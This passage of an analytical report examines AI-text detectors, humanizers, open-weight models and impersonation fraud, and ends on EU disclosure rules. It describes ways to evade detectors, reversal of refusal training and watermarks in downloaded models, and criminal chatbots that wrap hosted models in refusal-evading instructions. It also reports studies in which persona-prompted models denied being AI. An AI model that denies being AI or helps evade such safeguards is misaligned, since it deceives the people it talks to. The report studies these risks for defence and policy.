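Commercial detectors do much better with a few hundred words of continuous prose. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and an older open-source classifier, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews and novels, and on matching sets written by each of four language models. They capped the false positive rate and counted how many machine-written passages each detector missed. The ranges in the table cover the four language models.

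| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero went from missing almost no machine text to missing all of it because of how it scores passages. It gave about 0.7% of the human passages a score as high as any machine passage, so it could stay under a 0.5% cap on false alarms only by flagging nothing. Someone who needs very few false alarms therefore has to check whether a detector's threshold can be set that strictly, because a good average score does not show this.

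These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds using the same passages they tested. The detectors also did worse on passages of under 50 words, though even these are longer than most chat messages. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of very short restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short passages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words written by people and by newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a plain request. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, the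 three missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations.

Text that imitates an author resembles an impersonator's messages more than text that answers a plain request does. The detectors still caught most of the imitations, but a fraudster can send many messages and a platform may check each one only once, so some could get through.

### Readers who know how models write

Some people can match the best detectors on articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 English articles of under 1,000 words, half of them machine-written. In the first round, four readers who rarely used language models, or did not use them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones. They were confident in their answers, though they did little better than guessing.

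Five others, who often used models to write or edit, caught 93% of the AI-written articles in that round and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. They noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

The five readers differed widely in accuracy. One caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when the writer was a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers had that model disguise its style. The other four made up for this in the vote. A panel is also expensive, at $2 per reading or $10 per article for five readers. Pangram charged an average of about two cents per passage in Jabarian and Imas's test.

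In the Turing tests, by contrast, frequent chatbot users were no better than anyone else at spotting the machine. This may be because using chatbots often is different from writing with them. Someone could ask a chatbot for recipes every day without learning which words it overuses, and the unsuccessful readers in Russell's study included people who used models only for tasks other than writing.

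The texts also differed in length and in how the models were prompted. A five-word message has no room for the formulaic structure and tidy ending possible in an article of several hundred words. The models that wrote the articles mostly followed simple requests, while the most successful chat models were given a persona chosen to sound human. Russell and colleagues did not test their experts on chat, so it is unclear how much of their skill would carry over. A dating site's moderators would probably benefit more from long experience with machine-written chat than from a list of suspicious words.

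### When a model rewrites a person's text

Scam workers often write a rough draft and have a model polish or translate it. A test that compares purely human text with purely machine text doesn't cover this use. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human texts and had four small open-weight models write new texts, rewrite their own texts and rewrite the human ones. The table shows the share of texts that two leading open detectors flagged at a 1% false positive rate.

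| Detector | Model's own text | Model's text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |

Having a person write the first draft did much more to hide a model's text than rewriting did. A rewritten human text probably keeps some of its author's less predictable ideas and phrasing, which these detectors treat as signs of human writing. On this evidence, open detectors would miss most messages that a scam worker drafts and a model polishes.

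Newer models may make detectors less reliable. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages of American government prose in a stereotypical AI style. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so they tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the originals. The sample is small and covers a single genre.

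Commercial detectors are more sensitive to polishing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. According to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the share of rewritten abstracts that Pangram misses depends strongly on which model version rewrote them, so a detector's tested accuracy can become outdated when people switch to a new model.

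Whether it is correct to flag a human text polished by a language model depends on what the test is meant to measure. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) used a language model to paraphrase human documents, and Binoculars flagged 14% of them, almost the same share as in Perrone and Romano's test. Perrone and Romano count such flags as correct detections, while Shill and Nandi count them as false accusations. A scam worker and an honest person who is nervous about their English can ask a model for the same help, and the detector analyzes only the resulting text.

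### Why plain paraphrasing often fails to hide a model

Early studies found that paraphrasing defeated most detectors, but more recent results are mixed. Paraphrasing programs are usually language models too. They replace the first model's word choices with their own, which are also predictable and may add evidence of machine writing.

When Shill and Nandi paraphrased machine text once with a widely used older tool, AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%, so a platform that looked only at AUROC would have missed the decline. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike. Texts that had looked human began to look more machine-like, which raised AUROC, but some of the most obvious machine texts dropped below the threshold for a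 1% false positive rate.

Asking a model to sound human can also backfire. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, had a small open-weight model "humanize" machine text three times, and a RoBERTa-based detector still detected 95% of the rewritten texts. The rewriting raised the share of distinct verbs from 77% to 92%, compared with 57% in human writing, so by this measure the texts ended up further from human writing than they began. The experiment used one detector and an old model, so it does not show that every such request will fail.

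Rewriting aimed at a detector favours wording that the detector scores as human, whereas an ordinary paraphrase changes words without regard to the score. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that this kind of rewriting consistently reduced detection by all the tested detectors, including those it had not targeted. The evasion probably carries over because detectors rely on similar patterns.

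### How well commercial humanizers work

Humanizers are tools sold to make machine text pass as human, and the results of testing detectors against them vary widely. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram missed at most 5% of the text that one humanizer had rewritten, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and the model that wrote the original. Karr and colleagues used another humanizer on abstracts, and both detectors then missed more than 96% of the machine-written versions.

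Wang and colleagues analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which make the second finding look less general. Seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers on essays, emails, blog posts and other texts. On average, the detectors gave text from the least successful humanizer a 13% probability of being human-written, and text from the most successful 96%. The least successful was the same brand that had evaded detection almost completely in Karr's test. The texts and settings differed, and either the tool or the detectors may have changed between the tests. A claim that a humanizer does or does not work therefore needs to name the humanizer, the detector and the date of the test.

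Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that they changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, depending on the tool. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, based on 19 documents per tool.

Such mistakes would harm some frauds more than others. A tailored phishing email loses credibility if it gets a colleague's name wrong, and a fake invoice fails if the account number changes. A friendly message about lunch has almost no details to get wrong, so a humanizer could alter it with little risk.

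Developers can respond by training detectors on humanized text. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) found that earlier detectors trained on a few dozen examples fell close to chance against strong humanizing, while one trained against a constantly updated humanizer did much better. The gain was smaller when averaged over four kinds of alteration, with about 10% of attempts getting past the new detector, compared with nearly 14% for the best earlier one. Both sides will probably keep adapting, because humanizer developers can test their tools against the new detector too.

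### False accusations

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. On average, seven detectors flagged as AI-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The likely cause was limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable. The detectors flagged fewer of the non-native essays after ChatGPT enriched their word choices, and more of the American essays after it simplified them.

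Newer results vary enormously between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four simple statistical tests flagged practically all of them. A test that flags everything has a badly chosen threshold, so the extreme rates do not measure bias against non-native writers in particular. The study also had no manuscripts by native writers, so it cannot compare the two groups.

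The study compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered the rate of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. In both versions, the ideas were the author's and a human chose the words. An honest writer therefore cannot know whether editing will make an accusation more or less likely.

Some detectors also mistake formal human writing for machine text. The RoBERTa-based detector that caught 95% of Creanga and Dinu's humanized text flagged 76% of human-written scientific abstracts at its default setting. A stricter threshold removed these false alarms, but the detector then caught only about 1% of machine text.

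The leading commercial detectors now do far better on this kind of prose. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Karr and colleagues found no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero among 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. In abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The style of theology alone cannot explain the 27%, since Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts. Many of the recent authors may have used a model, but nobody knows how many did.

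A detector's low false positive rate can rise in practice. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and also counted essays labelled "mixed". It rose again when they counted applicants instead of essays, because each applicant submits several. Similarly, if a platform checked messages one at a time with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, someone who wrote 20 messages without AI would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

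Detectors are also most likely to be unfair on short messages. After the 2023 study, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin has an interest in that conclusion, but even if it is right, nearly every chat message is under 300 words. Shill and Nandi found that RADAR, an open detector, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold that should have flagged 1%. They also found that invisible characters made some detectors flag nearly all human texts, although cleaning the text first prevented this.

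### How many flagged accounts are bots

As in Schnell's essay example, most flags can be wrong if machines are rare. Suppose a dating site has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them bots, and its detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 90 of the 100 bots and 99 of the 9,900 people, so only 90 of the 189 flagged accounts, or about 48%, are bots.

The table shows how this share changes if the detector still catches 90% of bots.

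| Accounts that are bots | False positive rate | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

The false positive rate matters a lot here. Pangram's was 0.02% on scientific abstracts (fourth row) and 2.5% on a small sample of very short restaurant reviews (second row). Chat is more like the reviews. If a detector had the 77.4% accuracy that GPTZero achieved on single dialogues, and made errors equally often on people and machines, only about 3% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

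A second piece of evidence can improve these odds. Suppose that half of all bots, but only 5% of people, press a new contact to move to another app within two days. Of the 189 flagged accounts in the first example, about 45 bots and five people would do this, so 90% of the accounts with both signs would be bots. If the site required both signs, it would miss more than half of its bots. The calculation also assumes that the two signs are unrelated within each group. A second detector would help less, because detectors that measure similar patterns tend to make the same mistakes.

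### What detectors can do against fraud

Detectors are most useful for measuring how much machine text there is in a large collection, because researchers can correct the total for errors even if they can't tell which verdicts are wrong. If *F* is the share of texts that a detector flags, the estimated share of machine text is

(*F* − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

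If a detector flags 5% of messages, catches 90% of machine text and has a false positive rate of 1%, an estimated 4.5% of messages are machine-written. If scammers switch to a model whose text the detector catches only half the time, the same 5% would mean 8.2%. Anyone making such estimates has to keep testing the detector on current models. Comparing detectors also helps. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram to measure AI use in the press and checked 1,000 articles with GPTZero. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram classified as AI and GPTZero as human.

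Platforms can also use detectors to decide which accounts staff should review first. An account that a detector flags in dozens of conversations deserves more attention than one with a single flagged message. Platforms also have evidence that a detector lacks, such as how many strangers an account contacts and whether it sends them all to the same investment site. Banning accounts based only on a detector's result would punish many honest people, especially those who use a model to translate or improve their English.

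Even a perfect detector of AI text would clear a scammer who wrote every message himself and flag an honest widower who had ChatGPT tidy up his profile. A "human" result on a new friend's messages therefore doesn't show that the friend is honest. A request to install a trading app or send money is a much better reason for suspicion than anything a detector can find in the wording.

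## Why downloadable models make containment hard

A detector examines messages that someone has already sent. The provider of a hosted model can act earlier by refusing a request, marking the text or closing the account. Nobody can do this when a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The argument that this makes impersonation hard to contain has four premises:

1. Open-weight models are good enough to pass as human.
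2. A developer cannot recall or monitor a copy that someone has downloaded.
3. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards trained into it.
4. They can also leave out the watermark.

All four are largely true. Together they show that scammers could manage without hosted models, but they don't show that many do, or how much fraud better control would prevent.

### How far open-weight models trail

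The first premise already held in 2025. Interrogators took LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time in both the five-minute and the 15-minute Turing tests. Much smaller downloaded models wrote the tailored phishing emails in the Braunschweig experiment.

Newer open-weight models are far more capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each open-weight model lagged behind closed ones, based on when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

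LLaMa-3.1-405B was 71 days behind the leading companies' models when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Open-weight developers have kept pace for more than two years, but these figures don't show them catching up.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from four to eight months. They include two from Epoch AI, one from the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and one from its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete.

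| Source | What it measured | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

The choice of tests explains part of this range. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, which raises its score on that test more than its general ability.

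Amazon (2026) published figures that fit this explanation. The table compares two closed models from Anthropic with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Coding, Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
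| Very long tasks, private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Professional work, public | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on the public coding test but trailed them by at least 20 points on the private one. Amazon built the private tests from its own business, so they may favour Ergo over the other open-weight models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it is not a neutral judge of the closed models either.

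None of these tests measures how human a model seems in conversation. The nearest measure is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In mid-October, the top closed model was rated 1525 and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was rated 1488 (Yang, 2026, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*). By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the closed model only about 55% of the time. This is indirect evidence, because voters want a helpful answer rather than a convincing human, but it suggests that the gap in ordinary writing is small.

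Passing as human doesn't require the newest models, so a delay of a few months makes little difference. A model from 2024 can do it, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.5 in the Turing tests. The gap matters more for very long tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored over three times as high as Ergo. Running a whole scam without staff would probably need that kind of ability. Open-weight models can therefore already replace the person who chats, but perhaps not yet the person who manages the operation.

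### What a developer loses on release

AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on.

The loss also affects people outside the company. Text produced on a private computer isn't in a provider's stored outputs, so nobody can find it by searching them. Identity checks on customers don't cover people who use the model without being customers. Investigators lose a source, because reports like OpenAI's account of "Date Bait" depend on what scammers typed into the provider's service.

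The largest models are an important exception, because few people can run them themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Most users will have to rent servers or pay a hosting firm to run the model for them. A firm that runs the model can keep logs and ban customers, as OpenAI can, but a banned customer can try another firm.

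This exception does little to limit impersonation, because smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. If conversational ability follows the same pattern, a model as convincing as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, could have run on a home computer by early 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the Turing test with such a model.

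### Removing safeguards from a downloaded model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training only changes the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported reducing the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two tests, for less than $200 and with little loss of general ability. AISI wrote in July 2026 that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that safeguards had hardly hindered its own hacking tests of recent open-weight models.

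Several teams have tried to make safeguards last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its method survived many attempts to retrain the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) re-examined this method and another, and found that fairly small changes to the attacks could defeat both. A safeguard that survives the attacks its designers thought of may still fail against a different one, and the designers cannot repair it after release.

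Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this for biological weapons in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and they still performed poorly on the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

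Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tried to limit a different ability, writing working attacks on software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company measured this skill in the model and deliberately reduced it. Maier notes that the account comes from a launch announcement rather than a technical report, so it is weak evidence that the reduction would survive determined retraining.

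Neither approach works well against impersonation. A developer can remove texts about pathogens and still have a useful chatbot, but a model that had never read friendly conversation, personal stories or slang would be useless for most of what people want. Even if a developer removed a model's ability to converse, others could easily retrain it, because examples of conversation are easy to find.

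Refusals were never a strong barrier to this kind of fraud, because most of the messages look harmless. Safeguards matter more when a user describes the fraud openly or asks for an obvious threat, but a scammer using a hosted model can often avoid doing either. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model mainly saves the scammer the trouble of hiding what the messages are for.

### Watermarks in the weights

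Someone who runs a downloaded model can skip the software that adds a watermark like Google's or Anthropic's. To survive, a watermark has to be part of the model's parameters.

Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model can learn to produce watermarked text by itself. The mark was easy to detect at first, but it faded when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary text. People routinely retrain open-weight models for honest reasons, such as teaching them legal vocabulary, so many would remove the mark without knowing it was there.

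Christ, Gunn and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2024. They added a watermark by changing a model's parameters directly, and proved that an attacker who lacked certain knowledge could not remove it without ruining the text. When they altered the parameters at random to test this, the detection rate fell to 50% only after the text's quality score had dropped to 0 out of 100. However, they tested only two small models, both already old.

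In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing watermarking methods against changes that ordinary users make, including retraining a model, compressing it and merging it with another. They concluded that the methods were not durable.

Even a permanent watermark would cover only new models whose developers chose to add it, and unmarked copies of older models would still be available. A scammer whose unmarked model already passes as human has no strong reason to switch to a newer one, unlike someone who uses models for programming or science.

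### Chatbots sold to criminals

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots such as WormGPT as specially built for crime. In *Malla* (2024), Lin and colleagues examined 212 of these services and identified only eight underlying models. Some sellers used open-weight models with few safeguards. Others forwarded customers' requests to well-known hosted models, adding instructions meant to get around refusals.

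In 2025, the security company Cato Networks traced one version of WormGPT to Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

These services are poor evidence that criminals can build powerful models of their own, since most are existing models under new names. Criminals can also build such services on hosted models. The version that used Grok would still have worked if Mistral had never released Mixtral. But xAI could cut off the seller's access to Grok, whereas Mistral could not disable a downloaded copy of Mixtral. A seller who loses access to a hosted model can also switch to an open-weight one and keep the same brand and customers.

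Buyers mostly want phishing emails and malicious code from these services. The studies contain little information about how many people use the services for long conversations with victims.

### A covert campaign that reported using local models

OpenAI has given the clearest account of local models being used in an organised deception. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a politician who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

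The user's other reports described a much larger programme of propaganda and harassment, with 300 operators in one province. The reports claimed that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, running on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. It found posts that matched the campaign and did not appear to come from its own models, but people or another hosted model could have written them.

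The case partly supports the containment argument, because a refusal did not stop the campaign. It is unclear whether the campaign needed an open-weight model, since several hundred operators could have written the posts themselves. OpenAI learned of the local models only because someone used ChatGPT for paperwork. A team that also did its paperwork locally would have left no such evidence, so known cases are a poor guide to how often campaigns use local models.

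The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, most posts on X got no response, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In the wider programme, according to the user, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

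### Whether text is the bottleneck

These results suggest that the operators had enough text but too few readers. In a Russian network covered by the same OpenAI report, one member had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. ChatGPT wrote the posts with the same model, from the same prompt and on the same day, so the accounts' followings probably explain most of the difference in views.

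Fraud has similar bottlenecks. OpenAI considers paid advertisements an important reason "Date Bait" attracted targets, and Meta found that scammers still struggle to move and launder money. A downloaded model doesn't provide phone numbers, established accounts, advertising space or bank accounts. The companies that provide them can still act against a scammer, whichever model generated the messages.

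This objection is strong for posts, which took little work to write even before language models, but weaker for romance-baiting, where the chat takes weeks of labour. If a local model took over that work, an operation could pursue more people with the same phone numbers and bank accounts, until it ran short of some other resource.

### Why scam workers still use ChatGPT

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed all used hosted ChatGPT and had orders to avoid Chinese models. They worked for large, well-funded operations, which should have been among the first to adopt open-weight models if those models were essential to scammers.

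The insiders probably had little need for open-weight models. ChatGPT requires no equipment, works well in many languages and, in their experience, was available every day. An operation can also replace banned accounts. The insiders' habits therefore show that controls on hosted models had not yet become a serious obstacle, not that open-weight models couldn't replace them.

Their bosses' fear of surveillance through Chinese models may not last either. A Chinese company can read what people type into its website, but it does not receive conversations from a copy of its model running on someone else's computer. Bosses who distrust all Chinese software can now use Ergo or Large 4 instead.

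### How much risk open weights add

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should measure the risk open-weight models add beyond what people could already do with other tools. To estimate it, researchers need to describe the threat, the existing defences and the harm that would occur without open-weight models. They also need evidence of extra harm and an assessment of how easily defences could adapt, and they need to state their assumptions. The paper's review of research on several kinds of misuse, including spear phishing, found too little evidence to determine the added risk.

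A hypothetical scam operation shows how the harm added by open weights differs from the total harm. Suppose the operation uses ChatGPT and, with uninterrupted access, takes in $20,000 a day, or $600,000 in a 30-day month. Bans leave it without a model for three days a month, and it earns half as much on those days, so it loses $30,000. If a downloaded model could fill the gap perfectly, open weights would add $30,000 a month to the fraud, or about 5%.

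If OpenAI and its competitors became much better at recognising scammers, and the operation had no hosted model for 15 days a month, a downloaded model would be worth $150,000 to it. The added risk from open-weight models grows as control of hosted ones improves, because scammers have more reason to switch. Open-weight models also limit what a hosted provider can achieve, since a ban can at most push a scammer to the next best model.

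The evidence needed to replace these invented numbers does not exist. The Braunschweig experiment showed that downloaded models can raise click rates, but criminals could have used hosted models to write the same emails. Estimating the added risk would require comparing similar operations with and without access to open-weight models.

### What open weights are good for

Downloadable models have real benefits, and some of them concern fraud directly. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company, and AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw the model while the user depends on it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

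Researchers also benefit from downloadable models. In their longer Turing tests, Jones and Bergen could reuse the same LLaMa model, but not GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The Braunschweig team processed the personal details of thousands of employees on its own hardware. Detectors such as Binoculars need token probabilities that hosted services often withhold.

Open-weight models can also help potential victims. A small one could filter scams on a user's phone, so the user wouldn't have to send private messages to a company for checking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, used one to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems can stop many more attacks. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers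 adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

Restricting new open-weight models would therefore have a drawback, and it would do little to reduce this kind of fraud because sufficiently convincing models are already public. The case for restriction is stronger where a dangerous ability has not yet been released.

### What each policy can still affect

In 2026, the United States considered and rejected a ban on open weights, according to Mozilla. Governments and developers have proposed several ways to reduce the risk without a ban, and the table compares four.

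| Policy | Effect before the weights are public | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developer can watch for misuse and fix problems | None on downloaded copies |
| Testing before release | Can delay or prevent the release | Defenders know what to prepare for |
| Licence terms | Sets conditions of use | Binds companies that can be sued |
| Controls at hosting firms | None | Logs and bans for customers who rent |

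Moonshot AI used a short staged release for Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering it through its own service on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and publishing the weights on 4 November. Twelve days may be enough to discover that a model writes dangerous code, but it is too short to observe a romance-baiting scam, which can take weeks to reach a request for money. A longer stage would reveal more, but scammers who knew the weights were coming would have little reason to expose themselves to the provider.

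When a developer releases a model before publishing its weights, outside testers have some time to examine it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability and found it significantly below the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A similar test for impersonation would have to use a version without safeguards and a good persona prompt, as a scammer would. Someone would also have to decide what to do if the model passed, since many public models would pass too. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not cover open-weight models.

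Fraud is already a crime, so a licence that forbids it adds nothing to deter someone willing to commit it. Licence terms could be more useful against businesses. A developer could require hosting firms to keep logs or respond to reports of abuse, and could sue a company that sold a chat service that passed the model off as human.

Hosting firms are the only ones on this list that can still stop a user after a model is released. They have the most control over models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are too large to run on most people's own machines. These models are also the most likely to bring new abilities, such as running long operations unattended. A scammer who only needs a model to chat with victims can run a smaller one at home. The companies that provide the scammer's phone number, dating profile and bank account have the most power to intervene in that kind of fraud.

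## Disclosure duties and proof of identity

Some defences against impersonation don't require anyone to recognise machine-written text. Developers can train models to identify themselves as AI, lawmakers can require this disclosure, and people can prove that they are human. Banks and platforms can also make fraud harder at a later stage, whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

### Asking a model whether it is human

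The simplest way to check whether a correspondent is an AI is to ask it. Developers train their models to answer truthfully, but Gressel and colleagues found this training easy to override. They gave their WhatsApp agent's standing instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that an AI had written it. The team reported this to the major providers in August 2025.

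Those tests used a single set of instructions. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. They tested six models in text, four of them open-weight, and counted evasive answers as failures.

Most of the models nearly always disclosed that they were AI when their instructions simply described a helpful assistant. When the instructions gave them a human name and age, most disclosed less than half the time, even though the instructions didn't tell them to lie. Telling them to stay in character lowered the rate further. When the instructions explicitly forbade disclosure, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a general rule to disclose when asked still left the rate below 25%.

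The result for simple personas matters most to honest businesses, because a shop that gives its chatbot a name and an age, such as Jane, 34, may unintentionally deploy software that claims to be human. The tests covered only single questions in English, and all six models are now old, so current models may do better.

A contact's denial of being a machine is weak evidence if models rarely disclose what they are. Suppose one in ten of a person's new online contacts is a machine, and that people always answer truthfully when asked. If machines disclosed half the time, a contact who claimed to be human would still have about a 5% chance of being a machine. If they disclosed only 1% of the time, the chance would be 9.9%, almost the same as before asking. Yet people find denials reassuring, as the participant who questioned Gressel's agent did.

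Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that it can play a role but always answers truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. They argue that businesses using the model could not remove this behaviour the way they can remove a label. That may be true of hosted models, but people who download a model can retrain it, as they already do to remove refusals. The proposal also doesn't help people who never think to ask.

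### The European duty to inform people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. They must design any system that converses directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty also applies to providers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

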